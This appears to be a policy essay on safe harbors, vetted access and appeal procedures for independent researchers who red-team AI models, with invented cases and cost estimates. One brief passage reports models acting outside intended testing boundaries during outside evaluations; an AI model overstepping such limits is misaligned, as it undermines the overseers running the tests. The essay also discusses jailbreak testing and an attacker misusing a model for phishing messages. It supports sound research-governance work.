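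The number of reports a bounty receives can't show whether the safe harbor encouraged them, because companies often introduce it together with the reward and the reporting form, and people may be responding to the money. A better test would compare programs before and after they adopted HackerOne's AI statement, while their rewards and scope stayed the same. Companies that expect more reports may be more likely to adopt the statement, so the comparison should also include similar programs that didn't.

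In their 2024 memo, Klyman and colleagues respond to the point that plenty of AI safety research already gets published. They say that much of it comes from groups with direct connections to the companies they study, while thousands of less connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. That is plausible, but the memo gives no figures for how many of these researchers would start testing if they had a safe harbor.

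A more convincing reason to expect an effect is that some universities and other organizations review the legal risk of a project before approving it. In their 2025 brief, Klyman and colleagues suggest that the terms of service could deter these reviewers unless there is an exception. A lawyer would find it much easier to approve a study that the company has authorized in writing. The promise could therefore matter even if the researcher does not fear a lawsuit.

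### Whether attackers could hide behind the promise

Companies may worry that an attacker who gets caught will claim to have been doing research. The usual answer is that the promise protects only people who followed the rules, and someone can check afterward whether they did. A person who steals customers' data and demands money doesn't qualify under any of these texts. Many attackers also hide their identity, so they have less to fear from a lawsuit than a researcher who publishes under her own name. Promising not to sue honest researchers therefore shouldn't help attackers much.

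The 2024 memo goes too far when it says that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks". It argues that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. That may be true of a well-funded intelligence service, but a tester could still publish a prompt that a less skilled attacker would not have found, or lose control of a dangerous answer stored on her laptop. Confidentiality and storage rules reduce these risks but don't eliminate them.

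The difficult case is someone who attacks a system, realizes that the company has noticed, and then files a report. Requiring researchers to notify the company before each test would help to rule this out. Notice without a veto would be a better condition than advance approval, which would let the company go back to choosing its own critics.

### What happens to the account

A promise not to sue would have done little for Reid Southen, because Midjourney closed his accounts without suing him. Longpre notes in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that such a promise also doesn't prevent rate limits, which can stall a study that needs thousands of prompts.

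A waiver of the terms helps a little, because a company that has agreed its ban on jailbreaks doesn't apply to a researcher's work can't easily cite that ban to justify closing her account. But OpenAI can also end access when it thinks someone's use could cause risk or harm, and a limited waiver might not cover that clause. The company's monitoring system also won't take the waiver into account unless someone has linked it to her account, so a classifier could still suspend her during research that the company's lawyers had authorized.

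## Protecting researchers' accounts and vetting them in advance

Longpre and colleagues proposed a technical safe harbor, alongside the legal one, to protect researchers' accounts. In their model text, a company promises "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, a transparent appeal when it restricts one, and reinstatement if it finds that it punished a researcher by mistake. To keep these promises, the company has to tell researchers from other users. It could let outside organizations vouch for researchers in advance, or examine their claims after a suspension.

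### Letting universities and nonprofits authorize accounts

Under the delegation plan, a developer gives API keys to universities, nonprofits or public bodies, and each organization decides which of its researchers may use them. The developer can use the key to trace every request to an organization, which is responsible for any misuse.

Longpre and colleagues suggested a pilot through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program through which AI developers already donate credits to researchers. The first partners could include international universities and nonprofits such as EleutherAI. They cite the University of Michigan as a precedent because it acted as the trusted intermediary when outside researchers studied Meta's user data. The comparison is imperfect because those researchers analyzed existing records, while a red-teamer produces new and sometimes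 dangerous text under the university's name.

The developer could donate credits to pay for the prompts. Longpre and colleagues expected partner organizations to do the vetting in exchange for wider participation in red-teaming. That may be optimistic, because somebody at the university would have to read protocols, watch for stolen keys and take the developer's call when something went wrong, and the plan has no budget for that person.

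It is also unclear how a university would be held responsible for misuse. If it had to compensate victims, its lawyers would probably approve only mild tests, so researchers would be restricted by their employer instead of the AI company. Revoking the university's access key is a more workable penalty, but if forty people share one key, a single dishonest student can stop everyone's work. A separate key for each project would limit the disruption to that student's project.

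Longpre and colleagues concede that delegation is severely limited if companies pick only a few partners or leave out their critics. A nonprofit that had embarrassed a developer might never receive a key, and it would have no ban to appeal.

### Registering a study before it starts

Some companies may not want to share control over access, so Longpre and colleagues also outlined an appeals process that depends on registration. A researcher files a form with her name, API key, affiliation, research topic, timeline, and the forbidden subjects she plans to ask about. She later reports any flaws through the same system, which links her reports to her plan.

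When the company's monitoring flags an account, staff check whether the account holder has filed a research form. If not, they can suspend the account. If so, they check whether the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, whether the flagged prompts fit her topic and dates, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules. If the company still has concerns, it can suspend her account and explain why to her organization or supervisor. She can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, within a fixed time such as 30 days.

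Registration burdens a university less than delegation, since the university only has to confirm that it stands by the work. The company pays for the checks and presumably for the outside reviewer, though the proposal doesn't specify this. The company and the university share responsibility for abuse.

The affiliation check would exclude some of the people who most need protection. Reid Southen, whom Midjourney banned three times, is the proposal's only co-author listed without an institution. He might have qualified by registering through a nonprofit that the company recognized.

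Registration also doesn't prove that someone is a researcher. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts for repeated jailbreaks, and 100 of them belong to researchers. If 90 of the researchers and 1% of the other 9,900 users have registered, the company finds 90 genuine registrations and 99 false ones. A registered account is then about 48% likely to belong to a researcher, compared with 1% for flagged accounts overall. If only 0.1% of the other users register falsely, the likelihood rises to about 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a sponsor has to check who is applying, and why registration should lead to a closer look rather than automatic immunity.

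### What OpenAI and Anthropic built instead

The companies have mostly built vetted access programs. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, and it is now part of Daybreak, its line of cybersecurity products. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that OpenAI added two tiers, Blue and Red, on August 10. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers.

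The table draws on OpenAI's help pages and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A hardware security key is a small device that proves who is signing in.

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's program |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Blue for defensive work; Red for authorized attacks and vulnerability research | Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access |
| Open to individuals | Blue, with rare exceptions for Red | Defense only |
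| What individuals need | Age 18 or over, an identity check, a paid plan and a hardware key | An identity check, a paid plan, a description of their work and security controls |
| Grounds for refusal | Failed verification, region, risk or intended use | Work outside defense, unverifiable identity, legal environment or type of customer |
| Time to a decision | No target | A target of seven business days |
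| Withdrawal | If the plan or security setup no longer qualifies, or on policy grounds | Anthropic may "review, narrow, or withdraw" access |
| Appeal against refusal | Another attempt, if the system offers one | None described |

OpenAI requires stronger account security than it does for an ordinary subscription. Individuals have to turn off password sign-in and email recovery, and OpenAI warns that anyone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may be locked out permanently. Anthropic wants Defense users to stop using API keys by December 15, 2026, and until then their keys expire every seven days. Testers who run long scripts will have to set up another way to connect. These measures make account theft less likely, which helps protect researchers from being banned for someone else's conduct.

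Approval gives researchers different access at the two companies. An individual in Anthropic's program can use its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, for defensive work. OpenAI's Blue tier reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol. But the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards unless Red is approved and enabled, so someone who works alone normally can't get reduced refusals on the models that most need study.

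Anthropic works with the US government to review every organization that applies for Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also invites biomedical research organizations to apply for access to Mythos through the company's life sciences program.

Neither cyber program is a technical safe harbor, because both companies still apply their usage policies in full after approval and neither promises that approved users will keep their accounts. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems the user owns or has explicit permission to test, so joining it doesn't authorize a researcher to look for vulnerabilities in ChatGPT.

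Researcher access programs are closer to what a safety tester wants because they support studying the models themselves. When Longpre and colleagues compared these programs in early 2024, OpenAI offered researchers subsidized credits and Anthropic had a limited early access program. Credits help someone who can't afford thousands of prompts, but they don't stop a classifier from flagging those prompts.

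### The approvals that disappeared in August 2026

On August 19, 2026, nine days after OpenAI introduced the new tiers, approved individuals began reporting that they had lost Daybreak Blue. Several users wrote in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, that the verification page had gone back to its starting screen. Some had used the program for weeks and one for a single day. Several said they had received no email about the change.

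According to a notice in the thread, the cause was a technical issue that affected "a limited set of users", who would have to verify their identity again by following emailed instructions. Many who tried reported that it didn't work. One wrote that the identity check succeeded but OpenAI's system still recorded a failure, then blocked further attempts after the third. Another followed support's suggestions through more than 20 messages with an AI agent, then learned that support could neither change the account's status nor explain it.

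*Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) is a post by a user who lost access after being approved for more than a month. Support confirmed that a technical fault had caused the loss and told the user to reapply, but the new check found the user ineligible. Support then said it couldn't restore the earlier approval or change the new result, which it called "definitive".

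OpenAI later gave a slightly different explanation on its help page, saying it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected accounts. It apologized and wrote, "This was our error." The explanation doesn't make clear whether the fault erased valid approvals or approved people who hadn't passed. In the second case, OpenAI would have been right to check them again. That possibility is plausible because SiliconANGLE had reported on August 10 that OpenAI planned stronger barriers against unauthorized users, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

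We can't tell from the forum how many of the new refusals were mistaken, but the process was a problem either way. OpenAI admitted an error, then made the users apply again under current requirements, with no guarantee of approval and nobody in support who could overrule the result. After the mistaken suspensions in June, it had restored accounts without making their owners prove anything.

OpenAI was also raising its security requirements at the time. In an earlier version of the help page, from around August 20, it told individual users to set up a hardware key by September 1. It later moved the deadline to October 1. Some people who lost access through the fault may therefore have had to meet stricter requirements than the ones they had already met.

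### What vetting can improve

The best argument for vetting is that it gives a company information that prompts can't provide. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates on the leading models. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) described security researchers leaving American models for open ones, some of them Chinese. If the alternative is to block nearly everyone, a program that lets known defenders through is an improvement.

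Vetting can also be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic's system blocked in the morning and the company approved three hours later. The newsletter guessed that published work tied to a specific organization had helped. One case doesn't show what most applicants can expect, and this one came before the current program, when Anthropic aimed to decide within two business days instead of the current seven.

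There is less evidence that vetting prevents mistaken blocks and bans. In an email published by Fintable (2026), Anthropic's Safeguards team told a member of the program how to report a suspected false positive. Anthropic promised to review the specific block, which is better than a general complaint form, but the email also shows that approved users still run into blocks. OpenAI also warns that safety messages can appear after approval. Neither company reports on its program pages how often this happens or how many applicants it turns down.

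Vetting also makes people easier to hold to account. A company that knows a tester's name and employer can call them when something looks wrong, and someone who has shown identification has more to lose from misconduct. But a trustworthy tester can still run an experiment badly. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had acted outside the intended testing boundaries in evaluations run by two outside partners. It attributed the incidents to the test configurations and controls, and to the models' growing abilities. Checking the partners' identities wouldn't have prevented these incidents, so a review of dangerous work should cover the experiment as well as the person.

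### Who and what the programs leave out

A vetted researcher depends on the company even more than an ordinary customer does, because the company decides who gets in, which models the permission covers and when it ends. One factor in OpenAI's decisions is an applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem, although OpenAI's Fouad Matin told reporters in April 2026 that "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI has to ration risky access somehow, and this may be a sensible way to do it. But a critic of the company who is refused can't easily tell whether that factor was the reason, and OpenAI's support staff can't give details of the checks behind a refusal.

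The identity checks exclude anyone who needs to hide their name from the developer. Delegation works better for these researchers because a university could know who they are while the developer sees only the university's key.

Freelancers can join both programs, but only at the lowest tier of special access. They also have to pay for a subscription and, at OpenAI, a hardware key. OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits to cyber defense at the launch in February, and its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure to ask for subsidized access. These credits are for people who protect software, so a freelancer who studies whether ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice would probably not qualify.

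Foreign researchers face obstacles that they can't remove by behaving well. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel her to share her access. This concern is reasonable where a government can order a laboratory to hand over its tools, but an honest scientist there can't provide evidence that would resolve it. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

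Anthropic's program requires data retention by default so that the company can look for misuse. The retained logs can help a wrongly accused tester support her version of events, but they also let the developer see her unpublished findings if she is testing its model.

The programs cover only cybersecurity and, at Anthropic, the life sciences, which is their most important limit for safety research. A tester who studies flattery, bias, leaks of private data or advice about self-harm has no equivalent program at either company. Adding a program for each subject would take a long time and always miss new problems. Registration suits this work better because the researcher describes her own topic and doesn't have to fit a category the company has already created.

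### A review procedure for researchers

Existing proposals and rules contain most of the parts of a workable procedure. The procedure below starts from the registration plan because that plan can cover any subject. If a researcher needs to stay anonymous, a university or nonprofit can hold her name. Days are counted from when her account is restricted.

| When | Step | Main model for it |
|---|---|---|
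| Before the study | The researcher registers a plan, and a sponsor confirms who she is | Longpre and colleagues |
| When monitoring flags her | Staff check the plan before they suspend her, except in an emergency | Longpre and colleagues |
| Day 2 | The company names the rule and the conversations, preserves her data and decides on interim access | The EU's rules on statements of reasons |
| Day 10 | An employee who had no part in the decision considers her reply | The Santa Clara Principles |
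| Day 15 | If she appeals further, the outside reviewer receives the full logs in confidence | The Dutch court that read X's unredacted notes |
| Day 30 | The reviewer decides whether she acted in good faith and whether she should regain access | Longpre and colleagues |

Interim access should depend on what the account could do in the wrong hands. Let *p* be the chance that the user is an attacker, *H* the extra harm an attacker could do during the review, and *L* the loss to an honest researcher from a suspension. Leaving the account open has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and closing it costs (1 − *p*) × *L*. Suspension is therefore the better choice when

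*p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*)

If the two losses are equal, as they might be for someone copying film stills, the company should suspend the account only if the user is more likely than not to be an attacker. If the possible harm is a thousand times the researcher's loss, a chance of about 0.1% that the user is an attacker is enough to justify suspension. Nobody can measure *H* precisely, and it should include only harm that the attacker couldn't do just as easily with an open model. Still, one rule for all suspensions would be wrong, because the threshold depends on how much harm is possible.

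The company can also restrict access without removing it, by slowing the account down, blocking one subject or letting the researcher continue under supervision. In every case, she should be able to read her own transcripts, except for answers that are dangerous in themselves. Moving her to an older model would defeat the purpose of her test.

If the company doesn't hand over its logs by day 15, the reviewer should rely on the researcher's transcripts, and the company should not be allowed to object later that the transcripts are incomplete. The reviewer can keep details of the classifier secret but should tell the researcher the substance of the accusation so that she can answer it.

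The largest developers could pay a fixed annual sum for the reviewers, so that a reviewer's income didn't depend on which side won. Researchers could put down a small deposit and get it back unless the reviewer found that they had lied. A waiver for people who couldn't afford the deposit would matter more than the exact amount.

The company would agree in advance to accept the finding about good faith and to follow the decision on access, except in the most dangerous fields, where it could keep the final say. The August losses suggest that when a company finds a fault in its own verification system, it should also keep existing approvals in force while it rechecks them, unless it has a specific reason to distrust the user.

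### Three cases

The cases below are invented, and the costs assume that reviewers' time is worth $150 an hour.

A doctoral student registers a study of whether a chatbot encourages eating disorders when teenagers write to it in Swahili. She sends 3,000 scripted prompts over a weekend. She has replaced her API key since she registered, so the company's automatic search doesn't find her registration form, and its system mistakenly bans her on Saturday.

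On Monday the company sends her the rule and a sample of the flagged conversations. She replies with her registration number, an employee sees that the prompts match her plan, and she is back at work on Wednesday. The review takes three hours of staff time. If the search had worked, she would have lost no time. The main risk is that she planned the study in bad faith, but the answers she collected would be of little use to an attacker.

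**An attacker posing as a student.** A man takes over a student's university email account and registers a study of phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. The sponsor verifies his identity by sending a link to that address, which is too weak a check. He then asks the model to write messages that appear to come from a real hospital's IT department.

A genuine phishing study could use similar prompts, but his plan doesn't mention the hospital. The company notices this a day later and suspends him at once, because the messages could do serious damage. He appeals and sends a convincing protocol. The company asks the sponsor to contact the student's supervisor, who has never heard of the study. The company rejects the appeal on day 6. If he takes the case to the outside reviewer, the whole process might take eight hours of work.

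The attacker had one day to write his messages, and his registration may have given him that day if staff saw the form and hesitated. Companies should therefore keep monitoring registered accounts, and sponsors should confirm a study with a supervisor or by video call. An attacker could still get past both checks, but he could also have used an open model without registering.

Suppose a freelance tester registers with a nonprofit to study whether a model would help someone make a particular toxin. Halfway through, she starts asking about a second toxin that isn't in her plan. She says an answer about the first one suggested a more serious weakness. Research often develops this way, but someone looking for a recipe might give the same explanation, so her case is unclear.

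The company suspends her access immediately and lets her read her transcripts with the dangerous passages removed. The outside reviewer brings in a toxicologist, and they examine the full logs on the company's premises. On day 30 they conclude that she was careless but honest. The company clears her record and restores her ordinary account, but doesn't let her resume the toxin tests. Instead, it offers to run her remaining prompts itself while the nonprofit watches.

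She has lost a month. The result is also less independent, because under the compromise the developer runs part of a test of its own product. But if the reviewers had misjudged her, the appeal would have given her nothing that could help her make either toxin.

| Case | Delay | Review cost | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken ban | 4 days | About $450 | The company overlooks a valid registration |
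| Attacker posing as a student | None for an honest user | Up to about $1,200 | Harm before the company notices |
| Unclear case | 30 days | About $6,000 for 40 hours | An honest study ends early, or a dangerous one has already succeeded |

Reviewing 1,000 disputes a year would cost a developer about $6 million if every one were as hard as the toxin case. Most should cost much less, because a registration number or a call to a supervisor would settle them. A large developer could afford the reviews, while a small one might need to share a panel with others. Finding reviewers could be harder than paying them, since few people understand both toxicology and jailbreaks, and many of those who do already work for the companies whose decisions they would review.
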